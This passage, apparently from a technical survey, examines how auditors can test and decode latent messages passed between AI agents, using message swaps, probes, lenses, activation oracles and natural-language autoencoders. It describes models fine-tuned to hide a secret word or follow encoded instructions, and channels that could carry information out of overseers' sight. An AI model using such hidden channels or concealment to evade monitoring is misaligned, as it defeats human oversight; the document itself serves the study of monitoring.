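| LatentMAS, phi-4 | 99.9 | 23.5 | 12.9 | 0.0 |
| KVComm, Qwen3-8B | 31.6 | 23.8 | 22.6 | 24.3 |
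| Cache-to-Cache, Qwen3-8B | 23.0 | 21.3 | 22.7 | 6.0 |

With LatentMAS, the receiver clearly gets the private facts. Most models do worse with a mismatched message, taken from another example, than they would by guessing, because they follow it. Qwen3-8B chose the option that was correct for the other example in 64 to 65 per cent of cases, compared with 21 to 23 per cent when the message was irrelevant. Its pairing effect of 88.9 points includes the harm from being misled, so the 75.7-point gap between the right message and the irrelevant one is a better estimate of how much the facts helped.

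Cheng and colleagues also rewrote the facts as short prose paragraphs. Qwen3-8B still answered every question correctly with the right message, but its accuracy fell to about 5 per cent with an irrelevant one. The larger gap is partly due to formatting, since only about a fifth of the outputs with an irrelevant message contained a readable answer.

In another variant, the receiver got the original name-and-word facts as text as well as through the cache. It then answered all 500 questions correctly in every run, even with a mismatched cache. Because the task stayed the same, this is good evidence that the receiver's need to get the facts from the cache made the difference. It also suggests that plain text can protect a receiver from a wrong latent message, at least when the receiver only has to look something up.

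#### Where the facts may have travelled

A near-perfect score doesn't show that the facts were in the sender's latent steps, because a LatentMAS cache also includes the entries for the sender's prompt, which contained the private facts. The receiver could have read them directly from those entries.

Cheng and colleagues tried a version of the software that discards the prompt entries and keeps only the newest latent entries. Accuracy fell to about 3.5 per cent with both correct and mismatched messages. This fits the simpler explanation that the prompt entries carried the facts, but it doesn't prove that the latent steps held none of them, because only about 19 per cent of outputs contained a readable answer. If the prompt entries did carry the facts, auditors would benefit, because an operator can log the sender's prompt as ordinary text.

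### Ordinary benchmarks

Cheng and colleagues then used the same swap on questions that the receiver can often answer alone. They ran 500 questions five times for each combination of model and benchmark. They set a limit in advance and tested whether the pairing effect lay within it, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. They based the limit, 2.8 points, on the average gain over text agents that Zou and colleagues claim for LatentMAS. To meet it, the effect's 90 per cent confidence interval had to fall entirely between −2.8 and +2.8.

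All seven tests with Qwen3 models passed. These covered GSM8K and ARC-Challenge for the 4B, 8B and 14B models, and MedQA for the 8B model. The largest effect was 1.52 points, for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, with an interval from 1.08 to 1.96, so the right message probably gives a small benefit there. Only two of the seven tests would have passed with a one-point limit. Mistral-Nemo-12B showed no detectable benefit, but after correction for multiple tests, its results weren't precise enough to show that the effect was within the limit.

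The cache did affect the receivers' answers. When Cheng and colleagues filled it with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the real ones, the Qwen3 models got almost every question wrong.

MedQA shows how misleading a zeroed cache can be. Zeroing lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 75.2 to 60.5 per cent, a loss of 14.7 points that looks like strong evidence for the messages. A mismatched cache cost only 0.4 points. With no cache at all, the receiver scored 64.2 per cent, which allows the loss to be divided up:

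$$14.68 = 3.68 + 10.60 + 0.40$$

The zeros lowered the score by 3.68 points compared with no cache. A well-formed message about any medical question raised it by 10.60 points, and the right message added another 0.40.

Much of the 10.60-point gain may come from the format of the answers. The receiver gave no readable answer in 554 of 2,500 attempts without a cache, compared with 34 with the right message. Among readable answers, about 82 per cent were right without a cache and 76 per cent with the right message. The questions it failed to answer were probably harder than average, so this comparison favours the receiver without a cache, but there is no evidence here that the messages improved its medical reasoning.

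### What a null result means

A pairing effect near zero could mean that the receiver does not need the message, that the message contains nothing useful, or that the receiver cannot read it. A private-information task helps to tell these apart, so Cheng and colleagues treat it as a calibration of the test.

For LatentMAS, the calibration shows that the channel can deliver facts and that the swap can detect them. On GSM8K, the receiver probably did equally well with the wrong message because it could solve the problems alone. KVComm delivers some of the facts, but its pairing effect is only 9 points, about a tenth of LatentMAS's on the same receiver. For Cache-to-Cache, the calibration found no detectable effect, and a second attempt with the facts in prose gave the same result. Fu and colleagues trained its fusers on general instruction data with both models reading the same text, so the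 training probably did little to make them pass on facts that only the sender had. This result covers only one released configuration, and a retrained version might do better.

In *Draft-KV*, Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026) also found that messages hardly had to match the question, this time on ordinary benchmarks and with a much smaller Cache-to-Cache system. Qwen2.5-0.5B sent messages to Qwen3-0.6B on three multiple-choice tests. The channel raised accuracy by 12.29 to 15.44 points over the receiver alone, but replacing every message with one about another question changed the score by less than half a point. When the researchers tried larger senders, up to 8 billion parameters, the senders' own accuracy rose by 29.85 points across the range, but the combined system's rose by only 3.54.

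Training the fusers seems to have improved the receiver in a way that doesn't depend on what the sender contributes. This is the extra-capacity problem that the earlier survey described. An investigator who looked only at the benchmark gain would wrongly credit the sender with it. (When Wu and colleagues trained new fusers with the published recipe, seven of 20 tests did find a pairing effect, though never more than a few points from zero.)

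Calibration can also show that a channel doesn't work. With Llama-3.2-3B, the LatentMAS software produced only repeated fragments in all 100 test outputs. Swapping messages there would not have changed accuracy, so someone without a calibration task might have reported that the receiver didn't need its messages.

A channel that passes a calibration task of finding a code word may still fail to convey a flawed plan or a subtle change of emphasis, because finding a code word is a simple lookup. Cheng and colleagues make no claim about documents written by people.

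### When the sender knows more

An ordinary benchmark can produce a large pairing effect if the sender is much stronger than the receiver. In Draft-KV, the alternative channel that Wu and colleagues propose, the sender first writes a draft answer, and a small trained network converts the draft's cache entries into a form the receiver can use. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 37.45 per cent alone on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge. It scored 78.04 per cent with messages from Qwen3-8B and 36.40 per cent with mismatched messages.

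The sender's superior knowledge serves the same purpose here as private facts. LatentMAS has no such difference to exploit, because its sender and receiver are the same model. Wu and colleagues also trained the small connecting network, though not the receiver, to limit the harm from mismatched messages. This probably explains why the receiver is about as accurate with a mismatched message as it is alone. These are the developers' own results. The draft exists as text, so an operator could store it to give investigators something readable alongside the cache.

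### Changing when the message arrives

In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) tested diffusion language models, which start from a sequence of blanks and fill them in over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Each agent keeps its own text and sends four vectors of 128 numbers, which a trained adapter inserts into the other agent's computation.

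The experiments used three tasks. In the first, a small model called Tiny-A2D had to combine lookup facts split between two agents. In the second, one Dream-7B agent knew which of ten slots to look up and the other had the table of codes, so the first had to send a request and the second had to send back the code. The third used QASC, a set of science questions with eight options each, and gave each Dream-7B agent one of the two facts needed for the answer.

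| Task | No message | Right messages | Mismatched | One late exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split lookup facts | 8.6 | 72.9 | 9.3 | Not reported |
| Request and reply | 9.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 10.8 |
| QASC | 72.6 | 80.8 | 46.8 | 87.8 |

The pairing effects of 63.6, 100.0 and 34.0 points are large, and the intervals for the first and last are only a few points wide. On QASC, however, only 8.2 of the 34.0 points are a gain over having no message, and the other 25.8 are harm from a wrong one. The QASC messages were trained to preserve the answer's label, and the experimenters drew the mismatched messages from questions with a different answer, so these messages in effect pointed the receiver to a wrong answer.

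Gazzaev and colleagues also changed a single fact on the sender's side. Tiny-A2D's answer changed in 89.4 per cent of cases, and in 72.9 per cent it changed to the answer that the new fact implied. With Dream-7B, the returned code followed the altered table every time. Changing one fact is more informative than swapping whole messages because it ties the receiver's behaviour to that fact, but the experimenter must know which facts matter and be able to edit them.

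The timing of messages also mattered. The request-and-reply task needs an early message because the second agent can't choose a code until it knows which slot to look up. On QASC, however, a single exchange just before the answer beat four exchanges along the way by 7.0 points (interval 4.4 to 9.6). Gazzaev and colleagues suggest that early messages disturbed each agent's work on its own fact. They report no swap for the late exchange, so the 34-point pairing effect applies only to repeated messages. To say which exchanges mattered, an auditor would need to know when each message arrived and test the exchanges separately.

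All three channels had adapters trained for their task, and an initial attempt to reuse adapters on other tasks had no detectable benefit. The results show that small latent messages can carry decisive information, but they are weak evidence of how much information such messages carry without trained adapters.

### Where the audits agree

The identity from the July audit makes the studies easier to compare. Each row below gives, in points, the change in accuracy from adding the channel, the part of that change that remains when the message is mismatched, and the pairing effect.

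| Test | Overall | With mismatched message | Pairing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS, GSM8K, Qwen3-4B (*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*) | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| LatentMAS, GSM8K, Qwen3-4B (Cheng and colleagues) | −1.60 | −3.12 | +1.52 |
| LatentMAS, GSM8K, Qwen3-8B (*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*) | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| LatentMAS, GSM8K, Qwen3-8B (Cheng and colleagues) | +0.64 | +0.64 | 0.00 |
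| LatentMAS, MedQA, Qwen3-8B (Cheng and colleagues) | +11.00 | +10.60 | +0.40 |
| Cache-to-Cache, ARC-Challenge (Wu and colleagues) | +15.44 | +15.02 | +0.42 |
| Draft-KV, MMLU-Redux (Wu and colleagues) | +40.59 | −1.05 | +41.64 |
| Diffusion agents, QASC (Gazzaev and colleagues) | +8.2 | −25.8 | +34.0 |

The two audits of LatentMAS agree more than their headlines suggest. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, both found that messages lower accuracy slightly overall, that mismatched messages lower it more, and that the right message recovers some of the loss. They disagree about how much better the right message is than a mismatched one. Cheng and colleagues used five times as many problems and more runs, so their estimate deserves more weight. Different settings may also explain part of the disagreement. In the July audit, the models reasoned at length before answering but had to stop after 2,048 tokens,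 and an unfinished answer counted as wrong. A message that only helped the receiver finish sooner would therefore have seemed to carry useful content.

The two studies' results could still conflict on harder problems. The July audit found its largest pairing effect for LatentMAS on MATH-500, which Cheng and colleagues didn't test. Their design needs 500 questions, which ruled out the graduate-level science, programming and AIME competition sets on which LatentMAS was also evaluated. The 2.8-point limit therefore applies only to three benchmarks that are fairly easy for Qwen3 models.

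### What the test requires

To swap messages, an investigator needs access to the point where they pass from sender to receiver. In practice this requires the operator's help, and the operator must have stored the messages or be able to regenerate them. The swap must replace the whole message and nothing else. If the agents share a file or can observe each other's actions, information can still pass between them after the swap. In one of the games Jaques and colleagues studied, an agent moved only when it was going after an apple, so a second agent could learn from those movements about apples it couldn't see.

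The mismatched messages have to come from comparable runs. A message from a very different task may confuse the receiver because it looks unfamiliar, and one from a nearly identical question may contain the right answer. Cheng and colleagues checked for shared answers and found them in only 1.4 per cent of their GSM8K question pairs. Comparable runs may be harder to find in a deployed system that handles varied requests than in a benchmark with hundreds of similar questions.

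Detecting a small effect takes many runs. Suppose the swap changes whether the answer is right on a tenth of the questions. The standard error of the pairing effect on $n$ questions is then about $\sqrt{0.1/n}$, which is 4 percentage points for 60 questions and 1 for 1,000. Gains on some questions can also cancel out losses on others, as they can in an ablation.

For a single incident, an investigator could replay the receiver many times with the stored message and many times with mismatched ones. If the harmful output appears in 80 per cent of the replays with the stored message and 5 per cent of the others, the message very probably contributed. The investigator still couldn't quote the message or say which part of it was responsible. The July audit proposes narrowing this down by starting from a mismatched message and restoring parts of the original until the original answer becomes likely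 again. It reports no results from this procedure, and even a successful search would yield only a set of layers and positions. Someone would still have to work out what the numbers there represent.

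## Reading hidden messages with probes and decoders

Swapping messages can show an auditor that a receiver used its message, but not what the message was about. Probes and decoders might reveal more. A probe tests for one property chosen in advance, such as whether the message came from the planner or the critic. A decoder outputs words or whole sentences, so it can reveal things the auditor didn't think to look for, but it can also describe things that aren't in the message. Researchers have tried probes on the hidden states that agents pass to each other, but they have developed and tested decoders mostly on single models.

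### How a linear probe works

Suppose an operator has a store of unlabelled hidden states and wants to know which agent produced each one. Building a probe for this takes five steps:

1. Run the system on a few hundred questions and save one hidden state $h$ from each agent on each question.
2. Label every state with its agent's role.
3. Set some questions aside for testing, and keep all the states from one question together. Otherwise the probe might do well by recognising questions it has already met.
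4. Use the remaining questions to fit a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ so that $\text{softmax}(Wh + b)$ gives the right role a high probability.
5. Count how often the probe picks the right role on the test questions.

The probe is called linear because it scores each role by a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$. Researchers deliberately choose such a weak classifier because a large network might compute the answer itself from the state, so its success would be little evidence that the sender had already computed it.

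Even a linear probe can succeed without detecting communication between agents. When a hidden state has thousands of numbers, the probe can often fit a few hundred random labels perfectly, so only its score on test data counts. Training the same probe on shuffled labels shows how well it does by chance. Comparing it with a classifier that sees only the logged prompts shows whether the hidden state contains information that the prompts don't. Probing a single model working alone shows whether the signal is related to communication.

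### Telling the agents apart

*What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applied probes to a system of four agents that pass hidden states to one another. The agents worked on mathematics, multiple-choice science questions and programming. Linear probes identified both the task and each agent's role with near-perfect accuracy.

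An operator who had lost the agent labels on some stored messages might be able to restore them with the probe, but would need labelled examples from the same model and prompts. Each agent reads a different role prompt, so the probe may only be detecting the effect of that prompt. It also can't show which agent first had an idea.

The paper also found that the agents' states are highly redundant, meaning they contain largely the same information. This is compatible with perfect role detection. For example, if two states of 4,096 numbers differed only in the last one, which was 1 for the planner and −1 for the critic, a probe could always tell them apart, even though the critic had added nothing to the plan.

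Some of the states also indicated whether the answer would be correct, most clearly in the middle layers. This signal was equally present in the single-agent control, where one model worked alone, so it is not evidence that the agents checked each other's work. An auditor might still use it as a warning that an answer is likely to be wrong. The paper concludes that latent messages appear rich because of the underlying model, not because the agents learned to coordinate.

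Mou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyLaT*, looked for structure without training a probe. Their agents send six latent vectors and a short written answer each turn, both generated by a fine-tuned model of about a billion parameters. The researchers plotted the last latent vector for questions from five datasets, and the points formed a separate cluster for each domain. Two directions accounted for 70.5 per cent of the variation.

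Mou and colleagues take the clusters as a sign that the vectors encode meaning rather than surface form. But the datasets also differ in form, since some contain yes-or-no questions and others multiple-choice questions, so form could also explain the clusters in the plot. They also found that each agent's second-round vectors attend mostly to the other agent's first-round latent vectors, but they don't treat attention as proof of causation. They describe decoding the vectors' content as an open problem.

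### What fades over successive steps

*LatentLens* used probes to test how specific the readable information is. The researchers trained probes to classify each GPQA question by domain (physics, chemistry or biology) and by narrower subdomain. Each agent had a separate probe, trained once on the agent's first state and once on its first 20 states joined end to end. For comparison, they did the same with agents that write ordinary text.

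The scores below are macro-F1, averaged over the planner, critic and refiner. For each subject, F1 combines the share of its questions that the probe identifies with how often the probe is right when it names that subject. Macro-F1 gives rare subjects as much weight as common ones. A probe that receives only zeros can do no better than name the most common subject every time.

| What the probe receives | Domain, 4B | Domain, 8B | Subdomain, 4B | Subdomain, 8B |
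|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 21.7 | 21.7 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Text agents, first state | 85.2 | 82.7 | 33.4 | 35.4 |
| Latent agents, first state | 76.6 | 73.7 | 36.0 | 35.3 |
| Text agents, 20 states | 84.7 | 84.2 | 34.4 | 42.3 |
| Latent agents, 20 states | 67.1 | 52.2 | 23.3 | 16.7 |

The first latent state is nearly as informative as the text agents' first state, but it comes from the end of the agent's prompt, before any latent step. The prompt contains the question, so an auditor who has the prompts could learn the subject by reading them.

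With 20 states, the latent scores fall while the text scores mostly hold steady or rise. The latent states lose a larger share of their subdomain signal than of their domain signal. Measured from the zero baseline, the 8B model's latent states keep 59 per cent of their domain signal but only 36 per cent of their subdomain signal. Vectors converted with the matrix $W_a$ score even lower for that model.

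The longer message contains at least as much information as the first state alone, because its 20 states include that one. The figures show that the useful information was harder to extract with a probe. For the 8B model, the probe had to be trained to pick out the useful numbers among about 82,000, using only about 160 questions. Probes on text agents worked despite the same difficulty, so the later latent states do seem to add less readable information about the question than later text states do. Separate probes for each step would show more clearly where the readable information begins to fade.

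Recovering the subject of a question also gives an investigator very little information. The investigator wants to know what the planner recommended, and a probe for that would need hundreds of training examples with known recommendations.

### Readable to a probe, ignored by the receiver

The receiver from the earlier rotation example scores a message as three times its first number minus its second. The messages (2, 1) and (3, 4) both score 5, so the receiver treats them identically. If the sender used (2, 1) for new customers and (3, 4) for regular ones, a probe could identify the type of customer every time, even though this information would have no effect on the receiver's decision.

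Real systems can behave similarly. Probes can read a question's subject from LatentMAS's latent states, but *On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS* found that removing the transfer between agents did not reduce performance on mathematics and science. An auditor could therefore decode a message correctly and still give the wrong explanation for the answer. Auditors also need to test whether the receiving agent uses the message, for example by replacing it, as in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*.

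A low probe score doesn't show that a message is harmless, because a probe can miss information that the receiver can use. LatentMAS receivers retrieved invented code words from the sender's cache almost perfectly, but a probe that chooses from a fixed list of labels couldn't output a word that wasn't on its list. A receiver can also use its many layers to extract information that no weighted sum would reveal.

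### Translating a message by the belief it produces

*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) was an early attempt to translate the continuous vectors that small agents had learned to send each other in order to cooperate. In some of the games, one player had to tell another which colour or picture it was looking at. In another, two drivers who couldn't see each other had to avoid a collision. There was no dictionary for the vectors, and no set of messages with known translations.

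Their solution was to compare what a listener would conclude. A vector and a sentence count as having the same meaning if they produce the same belief about the speaker's situation. Write $\beta(z)$ for the probabilities that a listener should assign to the possible situations after receiving message $z$. The best translation is the sentence $s$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\beta(z)\,\big\|\,\beta(s)\big)\Big]$$

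where the average is over what the listener might be seeing at the time.

In the payment example, a latent message might make a listener 90 per cent sure that the record authorises the payment. The sentence "The record authorises it" would make the listener 95 per cent sure, "I have checked the record" 50 per cent, and "the record forbids it" 5 per cent. The divergences are 0.03, 0.53 and 3.43 bits respectively, so the first sentence is the best translation, although it slightly overstates the sender's confidence.

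Andreas and colleagues tested their translations by having players communicate through them. The players scored only slightly lower than pairs that shared a language, and the paper includes a proof that this loss is bounded. The test is demanding because a fluent but wrong translation would lower the players' scores.

The method would be hard to apply to a LatentMAS cache. It picks from sentences that people have used in the same game, and it requires an estimate of how likely the sender is to produce the same message in other situations, but a cache with hundreds of positions may never occur twice. The method also estimates what an ideal listener who knows the sender's habits would believe, and a real receiver may conclude something else.

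### Turning a vector into a list of words

More recent tools start from the activations of a large language model. The simplest is the logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It multiplies a hidden state from a middle layer by the output matrix, as if the state came from the last layer, to get a probability for every token. The most probable tokens serve as a rough description of the hidden state.

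One way to test such a tool is to hide something in a model and see whether the tool can reveal it. In one test, researchers fine-tuned models to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best earlier methods for reading the word from the model's interior, which were based on the logit lens, succeeded only 4 per cent of the time. The same methods succeeded 52 per cent of the time on models that were following a secret instruction in encoded text.

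The logit lens suits LatentMAS unusually well because each latent step is itself a last-layer hidden state. Applying the lens to that state gives exactly the probabilities the sender would have used to pick its next token. An operator could print the top few words for every latent step with almost no extra computation. But the vector goes back into the model as an input, and later layers may respond to parts of it that hardly affect the next word.

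In earlier layers, the logit lens often produces nonsense because the model represents information differently there. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, corrects for this with the Jacobian lens. The researchers calculate how a small change to the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would alter the final-layer state at that position and every later one. They average the result over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

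$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The readout is $\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$, where $W_U$ is the output matrix and $\text{norm}$ is the model's usual rescaling. The averaging picks out words that the state generally makes the model more likely to output, now or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the readout included "halfway" and "done", which were not in the prompt or the answer.

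The paper tests whether the model uses these representations by changing them. In one experiment, the researchers measure how strongly a state points in the directions for two different words, swap the two values, and let the model continue. In another, they suppress the whole set of directions. The model can still write fluently and recall simple facts, but it struggles with more complex reasoning. These experiments are better evidence than a probe score that the model uses the representations. Anthropic also reports that these representations affect the model's performance despite being smaller than others, so it is risky to dismiss the parts of a message that vary little.

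The lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, unless researchers extend it, and the list of words it produces doesn't show how they relate. "Approve", "payment" and "not" could come from a warning or a recommendation. Readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the model, and in the final layers they turn into predictions of the next word. Since LatentMAS takes its latent steps from the last layer, an auditor would probably learn more from the sender's middle layers.

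A cache contains keys and values rather than the hidden states that these lenses read. An operator would have to save the hidden states as well, or rerun the sender to get them.

### Asking a model about another model's activations

Language models can also describe activations in sentences. Patchscopes (2024) does this without any training. It inserts an activation into a new prompt, and the model continues the text as though the activation were part of it. LatentQA (Pan et al., 2024) trains the model on activations paired with questions whose answers the researchers already know, such as what tone a system prompt specified.

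Activation oracles extend this training to more varied tasks. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples, which included questions about system prompts, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words before or after a given activation. To ask a question, they write a prompt with placeholder tokens and add the activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own hidden state $h_i$ at each placeholder:

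$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

Giving every activation the same length as the state it joins lets the oracle handle activations from different layers, but it also removes any information contained in the activation's original length. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took only ten hours of processor time on a high-end chip.

The main worry about these tools is text inversion. An oracle might reconstruct the text the target model read and answer from that, revealing nothing about how the model interpreted it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says this makes oracles hard to evaluate. An auditor who already has the prompts would learn nothing from a reconstruction of them.

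PersonaQA is designed to rule this out. Researchers fine-tune a model on facts about invented people, then give it only a person's name and ask the oracle a question about that person, such as their favourite food. The answer isn't in the text, so the oracle has to get it from the activations. Earlier LatentQA decoders scored within the margin of error of chance on the original version. Karvonen and colleagues made their own version, on which their oracles for three open-weight models answered about 14 per cent of open questions correctly, compared with about 5 per cent for untrained oracles. Their oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35 per cent correctly.

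Those scores are low, perhaps partly because the facts are hard for any method to find in the activations. Linear probes scored only 25 per cent on a related dataset. The oracles also scored higher than the earlier methods on the hidden-secret tests, with 21 per cent for the secret word and 59 per cent for the encoded instruction.

An oracle that finds the secret word one time in five could help an investigator who can check its guesses. Its unchecked answers would be poor evidence, though, because it was not trained to express doubt and usually gives an answer even when its confidence is low.

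### Explanations that a second model can turn back into numbers

An oracle answers the questions it receives, so an auditor has to know what to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that doesn't need a question. One model, the verbaliser, writes a few paragraphs about an activation $h$. A second model, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards the pair for reducing the error

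$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

where $z$ is the explanation and $\text{AR}$ is the reconstructor. The final versions explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

This formula doesn't require $z$ to be true or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code that looks like English. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

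False claims were a bigger problem. The explanations often contained claims that could be shown to be false by checking the input text, and the rate of these claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved. Most were at least on topic. For example, one explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a specific chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring positions were more reliable than claims that didn't.

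The explanations have provided good leads when used with care. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations referred to the user's supposed native language long before the model switched. This made the researchers suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. The training data confirmed their suspicion, so the explanations didn't have to be accurate in every detail.

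#### Right activation, wrong account

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) explains why an autoencoder can reconstruct an activation well from an explanation that contains false details. In training, the explanation only has to help the reconstructor get close to one activation. It doesn't have to rule out a similar but false account, which an auditor needs it to do.

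Denamganaï tested this on one publicly released pair of models, using the reconstructor in place of a human reader. The reconstructor turned each candidate explanation into an activation, and the explanation whose activation was closer to the real one won. An activation's own explanation beat explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat fluent explanations with a single false claim only 60.2 per cent of the time. The standard error was 6.7 points, so the second result is hard to distinguish from guessing.

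The test had only 35 cases and treated the verbaliser's explanation as the true account, although such explanations often contain errors. Denamganaï also gave the method two advantages that an auditor wouldn't have. The reconstructor had trained alongside the verbaliser, and it could compare each account with the real activation. All the false claims concerned the content of a conversation, which anyone can check. Claims about a model's plans would be harder to test and may be less reliable.

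One false claim in an explanation can reverse an investigator's understanding of a message. "The planner reviewed the payment and advised approval" and "the planner reviewed the payment and advised refusal" differ only in the last word. An explanation could be accurate enough to identify the right message out of hundreds and still get the planner's advice wrong.

### Why the tools may not transfer to messages

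No published study appears to have used an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or the Jacobian lens to read messages between agents. The closest work is on single models that reason in latent steps. *LatentLens* cites a 2026 study in which Dilgren and Wiegreffe first check whether a model needs its latent steps and, if it does, recover a written trace that researchers can verify. It also makes sense to check whether an agent needs the messages it receives before trying to decode them.

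Existing decoders learned from models reading or writing ordinary text. The vectors in latent steps may not resemble any word, so the resulting activations may be quite unlike anything in a decoder's training data. Interlat's adapter and Cache-to-Cache's fusers change the numbers further. Oracles do work on fine-tuned versions of the models they trained on, which is encouraging, but fine-tuning may alter activations less than latent steps do.

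Cheng and colleagues' task, which uses invented names and code words, would make a good first test because the experimenter knows exactly what information the receiver needs. A decoder would get the latent vectors without the entries for the sender's prompt, and would have to identify which name goes with which code word. If it succeeded only when the prompt entries were included, it would probably be reconstructing text that the operator already has. The test would also need messages from senders that were never given the pairs, to measure how often the decoder outputs an answer that isn't in the message.

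### Checking a decoded claim by intervention

A decoded claim becomes much more credible if changing it changes the receiver's behaviour in the way the claim predicts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have shown how to do this within one model. They edit the explanation, use the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and take the difference, $\Delta$. They then add it to the original activation at a chosen strength $\alpha$:

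$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit". When researchers changed the explanation to describe a mouse, the model wrote about a mouse or a house roughly half the time. But adding "mouse" to an activation might simply make the model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had been planning.

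A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd number. The model nearly always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, the model gave odd numbers more often. A random change had less effect. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so the result suggests that the explanation had captured a belief that influenced the model's choice.

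An auditor could adapt this to a message between agents. Suppose a decoder's output is that the sender told the receiver a payment was authorised. The auditor would change that claim in the message to say the payment was forbidden, then replay the receiver perhaps 100 times with each of four messages: the original, the one with the changed claim, one with a random change of the same size, and one with an edit to an unrelated claim. If the receiver approves the payment in only 15 replays with the changed claim, but in about 90 with each of the other messages, that is good evidence that the decoder read the claim correctly.

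In LatentMAS, the auditor would have to make the edit while the sender is running and let the sender recompute everything that follows. The cache may hold the same information in many layers and positions, so changing one stored entry could leave other copies untouched.

A successful edit shows that the receiver responds to the idea of a forbidden payment, but the edit may have introduced that idea to a message that never contained it. Another explanation, such as the sender having described the amount as small, could also account for the same approvals. The auditor can separate the two explanations by changing the authorisation in the sender's input while leaving the amount alone, and then doing the reverse. Gazzaev and colleagues changed single facts in this way with their diffusion agents. The method doesn't need a decoder, but a decoder can suggest which fact to change.

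## Testing which agent caused the outcome

An investigator who has shown that a message mattered still has to decide which agent was responsible for the result. In a chain where every agent adds to the same cache, the agent that delivered the message may not have supplied the decisive content. The usual test is to run the system again without one agent's contribution and see whether the outcome changes. Investigators can do this without reading the latent messages, but the result depends on what the other agents know and on how the experimenter removes the contribution.

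### Removing one agent at a time

Suppose agents A, B and C each pass a latent message to a coordinator, which decides whether to pay an invoice. The invoice is fraudulent, so the system succeeds if it blocks the payment. Write $N$ for the full team and $v(S)$ for the success rate when only the agents in the set $S$ contribute. The removal score of agent $i$, also known as its leave-one-out score, is

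$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

In the first version of the example, A and B have both read the same fraud warning, and C has read nothing relevant. The coordinator blocks the payment if it gets the warning from either agent. Removing only A or only B changes nothing because the other still delivers the warning, but removing both makes the system fail. Someone who tested the agents one at a time would give all three a removal score of 0 and wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

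In the second version, A has read the supplier's registered account number, and B has read the one on the invoice. The coordinator can spot the fraud only by comparing the two, so removing either agent causes failure. The scores are now 1, 1 and 0. They add up to two, although there was only one success to explain.

### Averaging over every possible team

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, deals with both problems by testing each agent in teams of every size. For a team of $n$ agents it is

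$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The term in square brackets is the change in success when agent $i$ joins the set $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the agents in $S$ joined before agent $i$, if all the agents join in random order. So the Shapley value is the average change in success when agent $i$ joins.

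Three agents can join in six orders. When A and B have the same warning, whichever joins first raises the success rate from 0 to 1. A joins before B in three of the six orders, so A's value is 1/2. B's value is also 1/2, and C's is 0. When A and B have complementary facts, whichever joins second raises the success rate from 0 to 1, so the three values are the same as before.

The Shapley values always add up to what the whole team achieved, which is useful for dividing credit. But they are identical in the two versions, although an operator could safely disconnect A in the first and not in the second. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) makes the general point that one fixed number per agent can't account for interactions between agents. A separate calculation for the pair does show the difference:

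$$v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

This comes to −1 when the agents duplicate each other and +1 when they need each other.

Partial overlap also distorts removal scores. In a case from *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the reference values for agents A, B and C are 3, 11 and 0, while their removal scores are 0, 8 and 0. These figures fit a team in which B alone would have scored 14 points and A alone 6. Removing A from that team would not lower the score because B already covers everything A offers.

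The main drawback of Shapley values is the number of runs they require. Each agent can be in or out, so $n$ agents give $2^n$ possible teams. Three agents give eight teams, ten give 1,024, and 20 give more than a million. Language models usually sample their output, so each team needs several runs to estimate its success rate.

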